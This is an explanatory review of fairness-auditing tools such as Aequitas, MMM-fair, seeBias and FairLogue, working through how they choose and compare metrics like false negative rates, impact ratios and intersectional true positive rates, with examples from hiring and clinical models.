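AutoML software compares many models automatically. Suppose it finds one with 84.1% accuracy and an impact ratio of 0.70, and another with 83.9% accuracy and a ratio of 0.88. If the software ranks models by accuracy alone, the employer gets the first and never learns about the second. Under US law, rejected applicants could point to the second model as a less discriminatory alternative.

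Narayanan also trained models with each tool on HR datasets and compared them on several metrics, including statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, because no model can satisfy all of these when base rates differ. The results can't show that any of the tools is fair in general, because the same tool will build a different model from another employer's records, and even on the same records, a model can be fair by one metric and unfair by another.

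The interface assessment simulated how non-expert business users would work through the tools. It identifies missing features convincingly, but it can't show what real HR staff would do if the tools had them. The FairAware results suggest that a fairness display would help HR staff spot a disadvantaged group more than it would help them decide what to do about it.

### Aequitas's fairness tree in a clinic and in hiring

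Saleiro and colleagues worked with policymakers to design a fairness tree for choosing metrics. Users consider whether an organization will act on a model's predictions, and whether its actions will help people or hurt them. The tree points to metrics based on false negatives if the actions help, and on false positives if they hurt.

A nurse's call to patients likely to return to the hospital within 30 days is clearly a form of help, so the tree leads to the two metrics for missed patients. The false negative rate is the share of returning patients who got no call, and the false omission rate is the share of patients without a call who returned.

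| | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A | Result at a tolerance of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 25% | 40% | 1.60 | Fail |
| False omission rate | 6.7% | 5.7% | 0.86 | Pass |

The two metrics give opposite results. Group B's false omission rate is lower mainly because fewer of its patients return. Saleiro and colleagues preferred the false omission rate for a city program that could help only 150 people, because the program would miss nearly everyone in need. Here the nurse can call 410 patients and only 320 returned, so the hospital could reach most of them. The false negative rate is the better choice in this case because it measures the share of returning patients who got no call, which is higher in group B. Asking whether an intervention helps or harms people narrows the choice of metric, but the auditor also has to consider capacity.

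Suppose next that an employer's model recommends 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women for interviews. An interview helps an applicant, so the tree again points to false negatives, which are good applicants the model did not recommend. If the employer instead described the model as flagging people for rejection, the flag would do harm and the tree would point to false positives, but these would be the same good applicants.

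The employer can therefore use the tree to identify the right people, but can't count them without knowing how the 260 applicants who got no recommendation would have performed. The employer can already calculate the impact ratio, which is 0.75 and falls below four-fifths. In hiring, the tree is most useful for showing which data are missing.

Saleiro and colleagues do not report testing whether the tree helps people choose better metrics. Matos and colleagues begin their guide to clinical metrics by asking whether the labels are acceptable. Unacceptable labels could undermine any choice among error rates.

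### Trade-off displays and clinical reports not yet tested with users

The developers of MMM-fair, seeBias and FairLogue have demonstrated their tools on data, but they do not report tests with users.

MMM-fair plots the candidate models that form a Pareto front instead of combining conflicting metrics into a single score. A model is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Suppose three models have accuracies of 85%, 83% and 82%, and their true positive rates differ between groups by 15, 6 and 10 percentage points. The third model is not on the front because the second is more accurate and has a smaller gap. The user then chooses between the first two by deciding whether two more points of accuracy justify a gap nine points wider. Users can see how much accuracy or equality they would give up with each choice, whereas FairAware's sliders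 require them to set their priorities in the abstract.

Users can also ask a language model to explain the results in a chat. To limit errors, the toolkit calculates the figures, and the language model only describes them alongside the original plots. Swati and colleagues plan usability studies. These should test users' understanding as well as their satisfaction, because a fluent explanation could easily make users feel better informed than they are.

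The R package seeBias adds calibration to the usual comparison of error rates. Ning, Ma and colleagues (*seeBias*, 2025) left statistical parity out of the package's main display because groups can have different risks of disease. They also converted predictive values into numbers of people. For example, if 60% of flags are correct in one group and 45% in another, finding one true case takes about 1.7 flagged patients in the first group and 2.2 in the second.

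The seeBias paper demonstrates the tool on a model that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside a hospital. The model's true positive rate was four percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients, and its false positive rate was four points higher. These gaps looked small, but the additional plots showed notably lower predictive value for Black patients. The plots also showed that the model badly underestimated Asian patients' chances.

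Base rates probably explain much of this. Circulation returned in 59% of Asian patients, 45% of white patients and 33% of Black patients. If error rates were identical across groups, the identity behind the COMPAS dispute implies that the odds of a positive prediction being correct would be 2.9 times as high for Asian patients as for Black patients. A toolkit that reported only equalized odds would not have shown this difference to a doctor deciding how far to trust a prediction. The racial comparison is far from complete, though, because 63% of the patients were in a category called "Others", which included everyone whose race was unknown.

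FairLogue compares groups defined by two attributes at once. In the model of glaucoma surgery that Souligne and Subbian audited, the true positive rates were:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| White patients | 78% | 45% | 61% |
| Both races | 72% | 56% | n/a |

Comparing patients by race alone shows a gap of eight points, and comparing them by sex alone shows one of 17 (before rounding). The widest gap, 33 points, is between white women and white men, and it isn't visible in the average for white patients. A user who followed the common practice of naming white people and men as the privileged groups might not think to compare these two groups.

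Dividing patients into finer groups also leaves fewer people in each. The four groups contained between 130 and 247 patients in the test data. If about 19% of each group had surgery, as in the full dataset, each true positive rate is based on only about 24 to 46 people. SeeBias plots also work best with no more than seven groups, but a New York bias audit covers 14 combinations of sex and race.

When FairLogue's second analysis accounted for patients' other characteristics, the gaps in the glaucoma model did not clearly exceed those expected by chance. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two clinical uses, with wider gaps between the combined groups but little evidence that group membership itself caused them.

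The glaucoma model would probably seem biased to someone who read only the first analysis and fair to someone who read only the second. Souligne and Subbian advise reading both together. This is good advice, but following it is harder than finding the worst-off group on FairAware, which 28 of 70 people failed to do.
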